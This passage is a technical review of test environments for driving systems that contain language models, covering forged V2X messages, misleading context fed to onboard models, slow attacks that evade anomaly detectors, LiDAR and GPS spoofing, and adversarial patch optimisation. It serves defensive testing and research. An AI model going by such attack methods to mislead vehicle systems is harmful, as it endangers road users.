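# Testing language-model driving systems under cyberattack: benchmarks that join traffic scenarios, attack injection and language-model modules

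## Why traffic, cyberattacks and language models need to be tested together

A driving system is software that perceives the road, plans what the vehicle will do and controls it without a human driver. Some now include a language model, which may interpret the scene, choose a manoeuvre or exchange information with other vehicles. An attacker who can falsify the model's input may be able to change how the car drives. To find out whether that happens, engineers need a test environment that runs the traffic, the attack and the language model together. Existing simulators and benchmarks cover parts of this task.

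Suppose a car is approaching a junction at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and a parked van hides most of the crossing road from its camera. The car receives a radio message, apparently from a roadside unit, that the crossing road is clear. The message is false, because another car is coming from behind the van. The onboard language model receives the camera image, the message and the instruction to drive straight on, and its answer determines whether the car slows down. The image shows a strip of empty asphalt and perhaps the edge of a bonnet, so it does not clearly contradict the message.

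The outcome at this junction depends on where the other car is, when the forged message arrives, the language model's answer and how long it takes, and what the rest of the software does with that answer. A traffic engineer could run the junction a thousand times with truthful messages and never see a collision. A security engineer could show that the forged message gets through without learning whether the car would act on it. Someone testing the language model alone could give it the picture and the message, record the answer "clear", and still not know whether another part of the driving system would have braked in time.

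### The call for joint test environments

Yang, Gao and Rao (2026) called for test environments and benchmarks that integrate traffic scenarios, cyberattacks and language-model modules. Their commentary, *Problems and challenges in LLM-based intelligent traffic motion prediction under cyberattacks*, appeared in the journal *Security and Safety*. They write as control engineers and focus on motion prediction rather than driving as a whole. Motion prediction means forecasting what other road users will do next, such as whether a car will change lanes or a pedestrian will step out. They treat the language model as a predictor inside the vehicle's control loop.

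Yang and colleagues argue that a language model gives attackers an entry point that older predictors lacked. Attacks on conventional control systems falsify or block measurements. A language model also has a context, the text and other material it uses when it answers, and an attacker can insert a coherent but misleading description of the scene there while every camera pixel and laser return stays accurate. In the junction example, the camera works correctly. Yang and colleagues also list inputs in which image, point cloud and text each look ordinary and mislead only in combination, and sequences that unfold too slowly for a detector of sudden anomalies to catch. They describe the slow attack as a drift in the model's parameters, which fits a model that keeps learning on the road. If the parameters are fixed, only the context can drift.

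Yang and colleagues next argue that conventional detectors may miss a language model's errors of meaning. Such a detector predicts a measurement from a physical model of the vehicle and raises an alarm when the actual reading differs too much from the prediction. A falsified speed reading tends to leave such a difference, called a residual, but the wrong conclusion "the crossing road is clear" may leave none because it contains no number to compare. They do propose one numerical check. If the language model predicts that a neighbouring car intends to change lanes, that car should soon show more sideways speed and less time to the lane boundary, and software can compare both with the physics. This works less well at the junction, because a car behind a van supplies no measurements. They also suggest that vehicles compare predictions with their neighbours over secure radio links, which helps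 only as long as the attacker has not compromised those links too.

The remaining argument is that safety is hard to prove when a language model is part of the control loop. Control engineers have methods for showing that a vehicle always stays within a set of safe states. Reachability analysis calculates every state the vehicle could get into, and control barrier functions restrict its commands so that it cannot leave the safe set. Robust control, a related approach, needs to know how large a disturbance can be. If the gap to the next car is 20 metres, give or take one, the controller can add a metre to its safety margin. If the language model leaves the car out of the scene altogether, the controller has no error range from which to set a margin. Yang and colleagues conclude that formal analysis of such a loop is almost impossible with existing tools.

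This is the best reason they offer for building test environments, since engineers have to test what they cannot derive. It is also their most sweeping claim, and their own recommendations qualify it. They favour designs in which the language model advises and a conventional, verifiable controller operates the vehicle. Engineers could still prove properties of that controller, provided it does not rely on the language model to locate obstacles.

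The four-page commentary contains no experiments, so it reports no measured rate at which language models accept false context and no simulated crash caused by it. It gives reasons to build joint tests, but it cannot establish that language models are more vulnerable on the road than the neural networks they replace. Yang and colleagues think larger models may understand complex scenes better, but they see no guarantee that those models will also be better at resisting manipulation.

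### Scenarios, loops and messages

A scenario specifies a road, its users, a sequence of events and the weather, so that a tester can run the same situation repeatedly. For the junction, it would fix the van's position, the other car's speed and starting point, the light, and when the message arrives. The vehicle whose driving system is being tested is called the ego vehicle.

Testers can run the driving system open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test feeds the system recorded data and scores its outputs, often against what a human driver did, so the system's decisions don't change the next image. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what it observes next. At the junction, if the ego vehicle slows and creeps forward, its camera gets a clearer view past the van, and the model has a chance to correct itself. An open-loop test would count the first answer as an error and never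 reach the correction. It would also miss the opposite case, in which a slightly late reaction puts the car in a position that makes every later choice worse.

The message in the example is a V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") message, a radio message sent among vehicles and roadside equipment. V2X messages are useful because they carry information about places the vehicle's own sensors cannot see, which is also why the vehicle often cannot check them.

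Any part of a driving system built on a model that reads or writes language is a language-model module, whatever its other inputs. Two types come up constantly. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and outputs a trajectory or control commands, sometimes with written reasoning. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, express the VLA in one line:

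a_t = H(F(x | θ))

Here x stands for everything the model receives at time t, F is a VLM with trained parameters θ, and H turns the VLM's internal result into an action a_t. The action may be a list of points for the car to pass through, a profile of speed and curvature, direct values for steering, throttle and brake, or a phrase such as "turn left". The false message at the junction enters through x, so the action can be wrong even when F and H work as designed. Hu and colleagues sort the inputs into sensor data, processed maps of the scene, language instructions and the vehicle's own state. V2X messages have no category of their own, so the test builder must decide whether a message reaches the model as text or as an object already drawn into the scene.

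The survey also separates two designs that an attack would affect differently. In an end-to-end VLA, a single model perceives, reasons and plans. In a dual-system VLA, a slower VLM supplies guidance, and a separate, faster planner turns it into motion. The dual design arose partly because a large model has trouble reasoning and acting in real time. It also lets the planner enforce physical limits and safety constraints. The planner may therefore block a wrong answer from the VLM, but it may also act on that answer if it has no independent information about the hidden car.

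### Three measures

The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attack met an adversarial goal that the tester stated beforehand. Suppose that in 100 attacked runs at the junction, the model outputs "clear" in 60, the car enters the junction without slowing in 25, and it hits the other car in 3. The attack success rate is then 60, 25 or 3 percent, depending on which of these outcomes was the goal.

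A driving score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Simulators often multiply the two, so a car that completes 80 percent of its route with a penalty factor of 0.5 scores 40 out of 100. Because the score covers the whole drive, a dangerous second at one junction may barely change it.

Time to collision (TTC) describes that second. It is the time until two road users would collide if they kept their present motion. For two vehicles in line, with a gap d between them and a closing speed v,

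TTC = d / v

A 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a TTC of 2 seconds. The formula does not apply when the gap is not closing. On crossing paths, the calculation also has to check that both vehicles would be in the same spot at the same moment. If one car clears the spot half a second before the other arrives, there is no TTC, even though the cars nearly collided.

A car travelling at 10 metres per second will reach a stationary vehicle 20 metres ahead in two seconds. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, so the driving system can lose at most one second before braking. The car will hit the vehicle if a slow model, or one misled by a false message, delays braking any longer.

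### Faults and attacks, testing and verification

A car might receive a false report of a clear road because someone forged the roadside unit's message or because mud covered the unit's lens. The message looks the same either way. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a review of large pre-trained models in driving, describes how both faults and attacks can lead to dangerous driving. A model that developers install without adequate checks may detect objects that aren't there, causing the car to brake or swerve needlessly. A model with weak safeguards may follow a hostile instruction to drive aggressively.

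Faults and attacks call for different tests. Engineers can estimate how often faults such as mud on a lens occur and reproduce them by drawing faults at random. An attacker can choose a junction with a parked van, wait for another car and try a better message if the first one fails. A car that copes with 99 percent of random faults may fail every time against someone who has found the remaining one percent. A benchmark therefore has to state what its attacker knows, which inputs the attacker can change and how many attempts the attacker gets.

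Testing looks for failures, and one reproducible crash is enough to show that a failure exists. Verification supports a claim that failures are absent, or rarer than a stated rate, under stated conditions. When an adversary is involved, a thousand runs without a crash only weakly support such a claim, because they cover only the attacks that somebody thought to try. Any count of clean runs also has statistical limits. Yang and colleagues want test environments as a step towards verification tools. That order is reasonable as long as nobody presents a good benchmark result as proof of safety.

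### The model that drives and the model that writes the tests

Research on language models and driving tests covers two subjects that are easy to confuse. Some studies test how a language model behaves as part of the vehicle. Others use a language model to write scenarios or code for testing a driving system, which may not contain a language model itself.

Wu and colleagues treat the two separately and give examples of language models used as tools. One method uses two language models to turn a general description of a traffic situation into a formal one, then searches variations of it for critical cases. ChatScene, a language-model agent, converts a text description into code that builds the scene in a simulator. Another project has a language-model agent write driving software, runs it in simulation and gives the agent a rule-based assessment so that it can fix the errors.

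A driving model that overlooks a cyclist reveals a fault the test was meant to find, but if the model that writes the scenario overlooks the cyclist, the test is defective and passing it is little evidence of safety. When closely related models do both jobs, they may also overlook the same things, so that the scenarios never include the situations in which the driving model would fail.

A study counts as joint testing only if someone falsifies the information the driving system receives and a language model inside that system has to deal with it. A language model may be good at devising difficult traffic, such as a car that cuts in sharply or a pedestrian who runs out from behind a bus, but these scenarios are not cyberattacks, because the driving system receives true information about them.

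### How the standards divide the work

No single standard covers traffic scenarios, cyberattacks and language models together. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the United Nations address scenario safety, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence separately.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), known as ISO 34502, gives guidance on evaluating a driving system through scenarios during product development. It applies to limited-access highways and excludes cybersecurity, so it covers neither the crossing traffic at the junction nor the forged message. ISO's companion standard, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Scenario categorization* (2024), known as ISO 34504, supplies tags for sorting scenarios. It applies to SAE levels 3 to 5, which range from systems that still need a human to take over on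 request to full automation.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is poorly specified or not good enough at its task, such as a camera system that cannot interpret low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats and the electronic faults covered by the ISO 26262 series. It includes communication with a back office that can affect the vehicle's decisions, where that communication can lead to a hazard. An accidental error in such a message can therefore fall under ISO 21448, while a forged message with the same wording is excluded as a cybersecurity threat.

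Their standard is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). It sets process requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from a vehicle's concept to its decommissioning. It prescribes no particular technology and is not legally mandatory. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is legally binding in the countries that apply it. To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer must operate a certified cybersecurity management system and assess the risks to the vehicle, including those from its interactions with external systems. The approval authority or its technical service then tests a sample of the security measures, focusing on the high risks.

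For this step, UNECE uses "verify" to mean only that the authority checks that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. A vehicle could have all of these measures in place and still drive badly when one fails. A joint test would examine how the vehicle drives in that situation.

The preliminary standard ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, as well as the influence of AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside unit that detects objects. It does not detail specific AI methods. It also has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so it gives little help when a language model writes the tests. ISO lists both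 this document and ISO 21448 as due for revision.

### The UN rules on automated driving

New UN rules will make the quality of test environments a legal matter, but only half of the legal framework was in place by early December 2026. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved identical technical requirements on 24 June 2026 under two international agreements with different members.

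The rules already exist as a Global Technical Regulation under the 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a consensus vote of twelve parties, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining. The regulation does not take effect automatically. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each party is expected to start its own national process, and that a party that finds it cannot adopt the text gives notice of the reason.

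The 1958 agreement goes further, because a vehicle approved in one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new regulation under this agreement was expected to enter into force within about a month, whereas an official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) expected January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, supports the later date. It gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period, in late January 2027.

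Manufacturers will have to demonstrate that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and their test environments, including virtual tools, will have to meet what UN News calls "strict credibility criteria". A simulator that joins traffic, attacks and language models would have to meet the same criteria before its results could count as evidence. How these requirements will connect to cybersecurity is not yet settled. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require manufacturers to report when they identify a cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, whereas the earlier wording covered only units that an attacker had already compromised. Where Regulation 155 applies, the reports would have to align with it.

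## Reproducing the driving scene and keeping the simulators in step

To run the whole junction example, a test environment has to simulate a car that brakes like a real one, a camera image in which a van hides the crossing road, the traffic on that road, and a radio message that arrives at a particular moment. Engineers usually divide this work among several simulators that run on one clock, a method called co-simulation.

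### A simulator for each part of the scene

CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, provides the vehicle and its sensors. It runs on a game engine, software that draws the 3D world of a video game, and calculates how vehicles move and what their cameras, radar and LiDAR would record. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and produces a point cloud, a set of points where the pulses hit something.

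SUMO simulates traffic by moving vehicles through a road network according to rules for following the car ahead and changing lanes. It can simulate a whole town because it doesn't have to draw what each driver sees. SUMO can control when the other car reaches the junction, but CARLA has to render that car for the ego vehicle's camera.

Artery handles the radio messages. It builds on OMNeT++, a general network simulator, and follows ETSI ITS-G5, a European family of V2X standards. The V2X framework VaN3Twin runs on ns-3, another network simulator. On a real street, a busy channel or a lorry in the way can delay or block a forged message. If a tester skipped the network and handed the message straight to the car, it would always arrive on time, and the attack would look more reliable than it is.

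### Scenes from a game engine and from recorded drives

Designers modelled CARLA's streets object by object, so a tester can change almost anything in them, such as the weather, the position of the van, the colour of a car or the height of the camera. A simulated attacker can have the same access and paint a misleading pattern on a car, shift individual LiDAR points or give the vehicle a false position. But the images look like a video game, so if a vision-language model misreads one, the cause may be the graphics instead of the attack.

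AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source research simulator, starts from recorded drives. Its renderer, NuRec, turns the recorded sensor data into a 3D scene by Gaussian splatting, which represents surfaces as a very large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. The simulator can then draw what a camera would see from positions the recording car never occupied. NVIDIA's *Which simulation tools for autonomous driving include hundreds of pre-built challenging scenarios* reports about 900 ready-made scenes. NVIDIA has already run Alpamayo 1, its vision-language-action model, closed-loop on reconstructed scenes.

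According to Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES*, AlpaSim has a central program that keeps the state of the world, and separate services for rendering, traffic, vehicle control, physics, the driving model and evaluation. None of the listed services simulates a radio network, so a V2X test would need an extra service. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* describes a new plug-in system that might accommodate one.

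Recorded scenes are harder to change. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report on a newer renderer, explains that testers can alter how other road users move and where the ego vehicle drives, but the scene stays tied to what the cameras captured. When the virtual camera moves far from the recorded route, images blur, parts of objects go missing and stray shapes float in the air. At the junction, a tester could send the crossing car earlier, falsify the message or alter the finished camera image. Adding a van that is not in the recording would be much harder. An attack that makes the ego vehicle swerve also takes the camera off the recorded route, so the images may get worse when the car needs them to recover.

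The OmniDreams model generates images from a map, boxes that mark the road users, a text description of the weather and the frames it has already produced. It can show scenes that nobody recorded, such as a snowstorm or a car with a mattress on its roof. The tester has to check that each image matches the intended scene, because a traffic light missing from the image would mislead the driving system even without an attack.

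### When the other cars cannot react

Open-loop and closed-loop results can differ widely. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and came third in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge. They also ran other driving systems on 433 closed-loop AlpaSim scenes and compared the results with those from NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark. AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model, scored 89.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM, slightly above Lao Siji's 88.5, but 0.185 out of 1 in AlpaSim, where Lao Siji scored 0.907.

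Training explains part of this gap, since Lao Siji had been trained in AlpaSim and AutoVLA had not. But the open-loop scores were also a poor guide to how systems without that training would perform in AlpaSim. Of the four such systems that Gao and colleagues scored on both benchmarks, the original openpilot had the lowest NAVSIM score, 82.0, and the highest AlpaSim score, 0.377, although Lao Siji's speed-control software helped it.

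In this part of the challenge, the driving system makes ten decisions a second while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. A car behind the ego vehicle therefore won't brake when the ego vehicle stops suddenly. The scoring counts only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault. A security tester needs to be similarly careful when attributing collisions to an attack. If a forged message makes the ego vehicle stop needlessly and a replayed car hits it from behind, the attack caused the stop, but a human driver in the car behind might have avoided the collision.

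The simulator's vehicle controller can also distort test results. Gao and colleagues found that AlpaSim's controller steered and spun the car when a plan demanded more braking than the brakes could deliver. This happened in 32 of the 433 scenes when they passed their model's plan to the controller unchanged. An attack that triggers emergency braking could cause the same spin, and the test would then record a crash that might not happen on a real road.

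### One step of the shared clock

Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, connected CARLA, SUMO and Artery and added software that generates attacks. A single configuration file sets the weather, the sensors, the traffic routes, the radio power, the time step and the attack. Artery keeps the master clock. The paper also describes SUMO as the central synchronisation controller, but in the published algorithm Artery tells SUMO when to advance. One time step runs as follows:

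1. Artery moves simulated time forward by a fixed amount, from t to t + Δt.
2. Artery makes SUMO advance the traffic to the new time, using SUMO's remote-control interface, TraCI.
3. A coordinating program copies the vehicles' states from SUMO to CARLA, or from CARLA to SUMO, so that both contain the same traffic.
4. Artery updates its own record of the vehicles and sends their Cooperative Awareness Messages (CAMs), the standard broadcasts in which vehicles report their position and motion.
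5. The coordinating program stores the sensor data and messages or publishes them through ROS 2, software that the parts of a robot or driving system use to exchange data.

Artery sends the messages after the positions have changed, so a truthful CAM should describe the same moment as the sensor data. If the two disagree, the tester can look for the cause in the attack or in the simulated sensor noise.

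The direction of copying in the third step depends on the mode. In SUMO-driven mode, SUMO computes how the vehicles move and CARLA copies their motion, which suits a test that needs a lot of ordinary traffic. In CARLA-driven mode, SUMO copies the motion from CARLA. A closed-loop test needs at least the ego vehicle to move in CARLA, because if SUMO sets the vehicle's position at every step, the next update overwrites the effect of the driving system's steering. The published algorithm produces a dataset and has no step that returns driving commands to CARLA, although the ROS 2 connection could carry them.

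The platform can move, delete or add LiDAR points. It can also falsify the position or speed in a CAM, create ghost vehicles that broadcast from places where there is no car, and shift a vehicle's GPS position by a small random amount or a large one. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues measured the effects of only the LiDAR attacks. They recorded five minutes of simulated city driving (3,000 frames) and ran SECOND, a neural network that finds objects in point clouds, on the original and altered data. The detector kept 73.2 percent of its normal accuracy when the attack moved points by up to 10 centimetres, 78.5 percent when it added 300 points, and 91.8 percent when it deleted the most influential 1 percent of points.

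This was an open-loop experiment. No car drove on the altered data, so the percentages do not show how often a missed object would have led to a collision. The paper reports no results for the forged messages, the ghost vehicles or the false GPS positions.

### What a tenth of a second costs

Suppose a car approaches the junction at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Artery and SUMO have reached 10.0 seconds and place the car 40 metres from the junction, so its truthful message says 40 metres. CARLA has only reached 9.9 seconds and still draws the car where it was 100 milliseconds earlier. The difference is

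20 m/s × 0.1 s = 2 m

and the camera shows the car 42 metres away. If the driving system rejects any message that differs from the camera by more than 1.5 metres, it will reject this truthful one. It will accept a forged message that says 43 metres, which is only one metre from what the camera shows but three metres from the truth.

A paired run consists of two runs that are identical except that one receives attacked or degraded information. A constant delay may cancel out when the two are compared, but a varying delay does not. The LiDAR attack that moves points recalculates each point cloud 40 times. If every simulator runs at its own pace, this extra work could slow CARLA in the attacked run only, and the tester would mistake the delay's effect for the attack's. A master clock prevents this by making the other simulators wait.

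Waiting causes a different problem when the driving system contains a slow language model. If simulated time stops while the model works, a two-second delay has no effect on the car's driving. The test environment therefore has to measure the delay and apply the answer two seconds later in simulated time, after a car at 20 metres per second has travelled 40 metres. Lao Siji's much smaller model avoids this problem because it typically needs 42 milliseconds and has 100 milliseconds between decisions.

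A renderer can also limit when an attack takes effect. OmniDreams generates images in groups of 8 frames for one camera or 16 for four cameras. At 30 frames per second, 8 frames cover about 0.27 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels more than 5 metres. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, AlpaSim fixes the paths of all road users for this interval before it requests the images, mainly to keep events in the right order. A forged message that arrives early in the interval therefore cannot change the car's path until the next group begins.

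### Writing a scenario down and repeating it

*Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025), a survey of scenario generation and analysis, distinguishes sensor recordings, which can test perception, from simulator scenario files, which can test planning and control. Testing perception, planning and control together requires a scenario file from which the simulator can also produce the sensor data.

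OpenSCENARIO, a standard from the industry association ASAM, describes the road users, what they do and the conditions around them. In one example, a faster car overtakes the ego vehicle and moves into the gap ahead of it, then returns to the centre lane to avoid the vehicle in front. The tester can vary starting positions and speeds to get many versions of the same event. Scenic, a programming language for scenes, lets the tester write such values as ranges. A tester might place a van 10 to 20 metres before the junction, and Scenic draws a distance from that range each time it creates a scene.

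To reproduce a scene, the tester fixes the seed, the number from which a random number generator starts. Traffic, radio losses, sensor noise and the language model's choice of words may all involve random numbers, so each needs its own generator with a recorded seed. If they shared one generator, a single extra draw by the attack software would change every later draw, and the attacked run would have different traffic from the clean one. Even with fixed seeds, graphics processors can give slightly different results when parallel calculations finish in a different order. Repeating the clean run several times shows how much the outcome varies without an attack.

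Variation between training runs affects comparisons of two driving systems. In the Lao Siji experiments, Gao and colleagues trained their final system from three seeds and treated AlpaSim score differences of less than 0.020 as unresolved. With only one training run, the threshold was 0.034.

Language models can also write scenario files. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) turns plain-language requests into street maps with SUMO traffic. Of 200 requests, 193 produced a scenario that ran, compared with 144 for an earlier tool. PlannerForge delivered 92 to 96 percent of the cities, road types and vehicles requested, so a scenario that runs may still differ from the request.

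### Libraries of scenarios

A tester can also start from an existing scenario library. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) offered an early common platform for dangerous scenarios in CARLA. Bench2Drive followed in 2024 with a set of short routes, and *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added test items based on standards and consumer crash-test programmes.

| Library | Size | Content | Attacks on the car's information |
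|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 2,352 scenarios | 8 pre-crash situations, 10 routes for each | On perception models, separately from driving |
| Bench2Drive | 220 short routes | 44 categories | None |
| Safety2Drive | 70 test items with adjustable settings | Includes car following, emergency braking, overtaking, merging and parking | On perception models, separately from driving |

The libraries' sizes are hard to compare because their units differ. SafeBench's 2,352 scenarios are variations on eight situations, whereas one Safety2Drive item can produce any number of scenarios. Li and colleagues used eight items with ten versions each in their experiments.

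Xu and colleagues generated 3,140 scenarios for SafeBench, ran four driving systems on them and kept those in which at least two systems crashed. This selection finds weaknesses efficiently but is a poor starting point for measuring an attack, because the driving system they used to tune the scenarios already crashed in 77 to 81 percent of the selected ones, depending on the generation method. A forged message could raise the crash rate by about 20 percentage points at most. SafeBench also predates the common use of language models in driving systems, and Xu and colleagues tested only systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward).

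Safety2Drive comes closer to a joint test because it contains traffic scenarios, attacks and a driving system with a language model. It draws on ISO 34504 and other documents. The library can alter camera images and LiDAR data, place printed patches or camouflage in the scene, and plant a hidden trigger in a model's training data.

The effect of an attack depended heavily on the traffic situation. Li and colleagues scored YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, from 0 to 1 on how well it found cars. A patch lowered the score from 0.839 to 0.381 when the ego vehicle met oncoming traffic, but left it at 0.990 in a right turn. Testing the patch in only one of these situations would have made it look either severe or harmless. Another attack, which altered the camera image directly, cut the score from 0.883 to 0.243 when a pedestrian suddenly crossed. The score measures only car detection, so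 it does not show whether the system would have detected the pedestrian.

Li and colleagues ran complete driving systems only without attacks. One of them was LMDrive, which uses a language model. It had the highest average driving score of the four systems they tested, and it committed no infractions. In two of the eight scenarios, including the one with the pedestrian, it completed just 2 percent of its route. The infraction penalty is

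P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight. For a collision with a pedestrian, c is 1, so one such collision halves the score. A car that hardly moves has a perfect penalty factor of 1, which is why a tester needs to look at route completion as well. Safety2Drive has yet to show what LMDrive does when an attacker alters its camera image.

### Language models that invent dangerous traffic

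In many studies of generated traffic, an "adversarial" scenario is one in which another road user behaves badly, and the "attacker" is that car or pedestrian. A high attack success rate in such a study is therefore not evidence of vulnerability to cyberattacks.

*LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to choose which cars should drive dangerously. The researchers ran 485 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator. The language model wrote a short program that ranked the surrounding cars by how dangerous they could become. After each simulation, it received the share of scenes that ended in a collision, suggested changes and rewrote the program. A separate traffic-prediction model then proposed paths for the chosen cars, and the software picked those paths most likely to cause a collision.

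With one misbehaving car, the ego vehicle crashed in 45.0 percent of scenes, compared with 37.9 percent when the software chose the car with the lowest time to collision. The crash rate rose to 50.8 percent with two misbehaving cars and 54.8 percent with three, but a fourth and fifth made no further difference. When Mei and colleagues tested an ego vehicle that only replayed its recorded path, two misbehaving cars hit it in 90.4 percent of scenes. It could not brake or steer away, so tests that replay the ego vehicle's driving can greatly overstate the danger.

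The generated scenes were also useful for training. A driving system trained on scenes with two misbehaving cars crashed in 8.8 percent of ordinary test scenes, compared with 22.6 percent for one trained only on the original recordings. Mei and colleagues did not test either system against false messages.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ScenGE, a method that uses a language model to invent the danger in a driving scene. ScenGE starts from a harmless description, such as a car driving through a junction. The model receives relevant traffic rules, driving-test questions and descriptions of common crashes, and proposes a road user who creates a plausible threat. Software inserts the proposal into a Scenic template that CARLA can run. ScenGE then adds ten background cars and changes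 the paths of the four that most influence the situation, bringing them closer to the ego vehicle and into its line of sight to the threat while keeping their movements smooth.

With ScenGE, three driving systems trained by reinforcement learning crashed at an average rate of 82.0 percent across 800 scenarios. ChatScene, which retrieves and assembles ready-made pieces of Scenic code, reached 75.1 percent. The paper's headline figure of 31.96 percent matches the percentage-point gap between ScenGE and the average of the five competing methods, but ScenGE's lead over ChatScene, the best of them, is 6.9 points. Changing the paths of six cars caused fewer collisions than changing two. Liu and colleagues suspect that the cars got in each other's way and that the resulting disorder made the ego vehicle more cautious.

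LMDrive handled the added traffic much better than the other systems. Its driving score fell from 87.7 on empty routes to 83.7 with one dangerous road user and 80.4 with the background cars added. The reported spread was 2.4 points for the first score and 5.5 for the last, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Liu and colleagues also re-created two of the scenarios with a real automated vehicle on a closed road and repeated each 15 times. In 11 of the 15 pedestrian runs, the vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. In 9 of the 15 left-turn runs, it failed to change course for an oncoming scooter. The hidden-pedestrian scenario would be a good starting point for a cyberattack test in which a forged message reports that the road is clear.

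## Injecting attacks on sensors and positioning

An attacker could make the ego vehicle miss the crossing car at the junction without sending it any false message, for example by placing a mirror at the roadside to deflect the vehicle's LiDAR pulses or by disturbing its camera with electromagnetic interference. A tester can reproduce such an attack in simulation by changing the scene, the raw signal that reaches the sensor, the data the sensor produces, or the list of detected objects that the perception software passes to the planner.

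### Four places to insert an attack

| Place | Example | What the test covers | What it assumes about the attacker | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the scene | Printed patch on the road | Viewing angle, distance and everything after the sensor | Can reach a place on the vehicle's route | Rendering, and work to make the object look right |
| Raw signal | Counterfeit satellite signal | The sensor's own reaction to the attack | Has suitable equipment and gets within range | Detailed physics or real hardware |
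| Sensor data | Extra LiDAR points | Perception, planning and control | Has already deceived the sensor or can alter data inside the car | Low |
| Object list | Deleted car | Planning and control | Nothing | Very low |

When the attack is an object in the scene, the simulator renders it from each position of the car. A patch on the road covers only a few pixels at first and grows in the image as the car approaches, and a lorry may hide it at the decisive moment.

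Raw signals are much harder to simulate. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that shows the same false object to a camera and a LiDAR. A full simulation would have needed precise models of an infrared laser and of electromagnetic interference, so the researchers edited recorded images and point clouds instead. Their results hold only if both physical attacks work and stay coordinated.

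Edited data may look unlike anything a real sensor would produce. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of LiDAR attacks, reduces this problem by cutting the laser returns of real cars out of Waymo's recordings and pasting them into other scenes. The false car then has realistic gaps and brightness for its distance. It appears 15 to 20 metres ahead and stays at the same distance and bearing, as if an attacker were driving alongside. This makes it a poor test of emergency braking, because the vehicle under attack never gets closer to it.

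Changing the object list is easiest, but an end-to-end vision-language-action (VLA) model may not have one, in which case the tester has to alter the images or other inputs. The *MetAdv* platform (2025) combines 23 digital and 10 physical attack methods in a closed loop, and can run them with simulated software, real hardware or a whole vehicle.

### How attackers optimise a change

Many camera attacks come from an optimisation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, give the general form:

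max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ < ε

Here x is the original image, δ is the change, f is the model and y is the correct answer. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ε limits the size of the change. With p = ∞, each pixel value must change by less than ε. Li and colleagues set ε to 5, which is hard to see on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The average precision of one camera-based object detector fell from 29.8 to between 2.6 and 8.3, depending on the optimisation method.

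Without a limit on how much the attacker can change the image, the problem has trivial solutions. For example, the attacker could replace the picture of the junction with one of an empty road. The model would then be right to report no cars, so the tester would learn nothing about it.

Even a small change to a camera image can be impossible to make on a real road. The formula sets every pixel separately, including those that show the sky and moving cars, and the attacker would have to produce a new pattern for each frame. Edits to other sensor data can be similarly unrealistic. An edited point cloud can contain a point behind a solid van, where no laser pulse could reach, and an edited position can jump 50 metres in a tenth of a second, which implies a speed of 500 metres per second.

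For a physical attack, the optimisation has to find one pattern that works from many distances and angles, without colours that a printer cannot reproduce or fine contrasts that a distant camera would blur. The tester also needs to compare this pattern with an unoptimised one. When Li and colleagues put an optimised patch on a car in CARLA, the detector YOLOv5's score for finding cars dropped from 99.8 to 16.5 out of 100. A patch of random colours already lowered it to 24.3, so most of the drop came from covering part of the car. When camouflage was painted over the whole car, however, random colours left the score at 98.2, while two optimised patterns lowered it to 56.2 and 62.5.

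### A mirror, measured first and simulated afterwards

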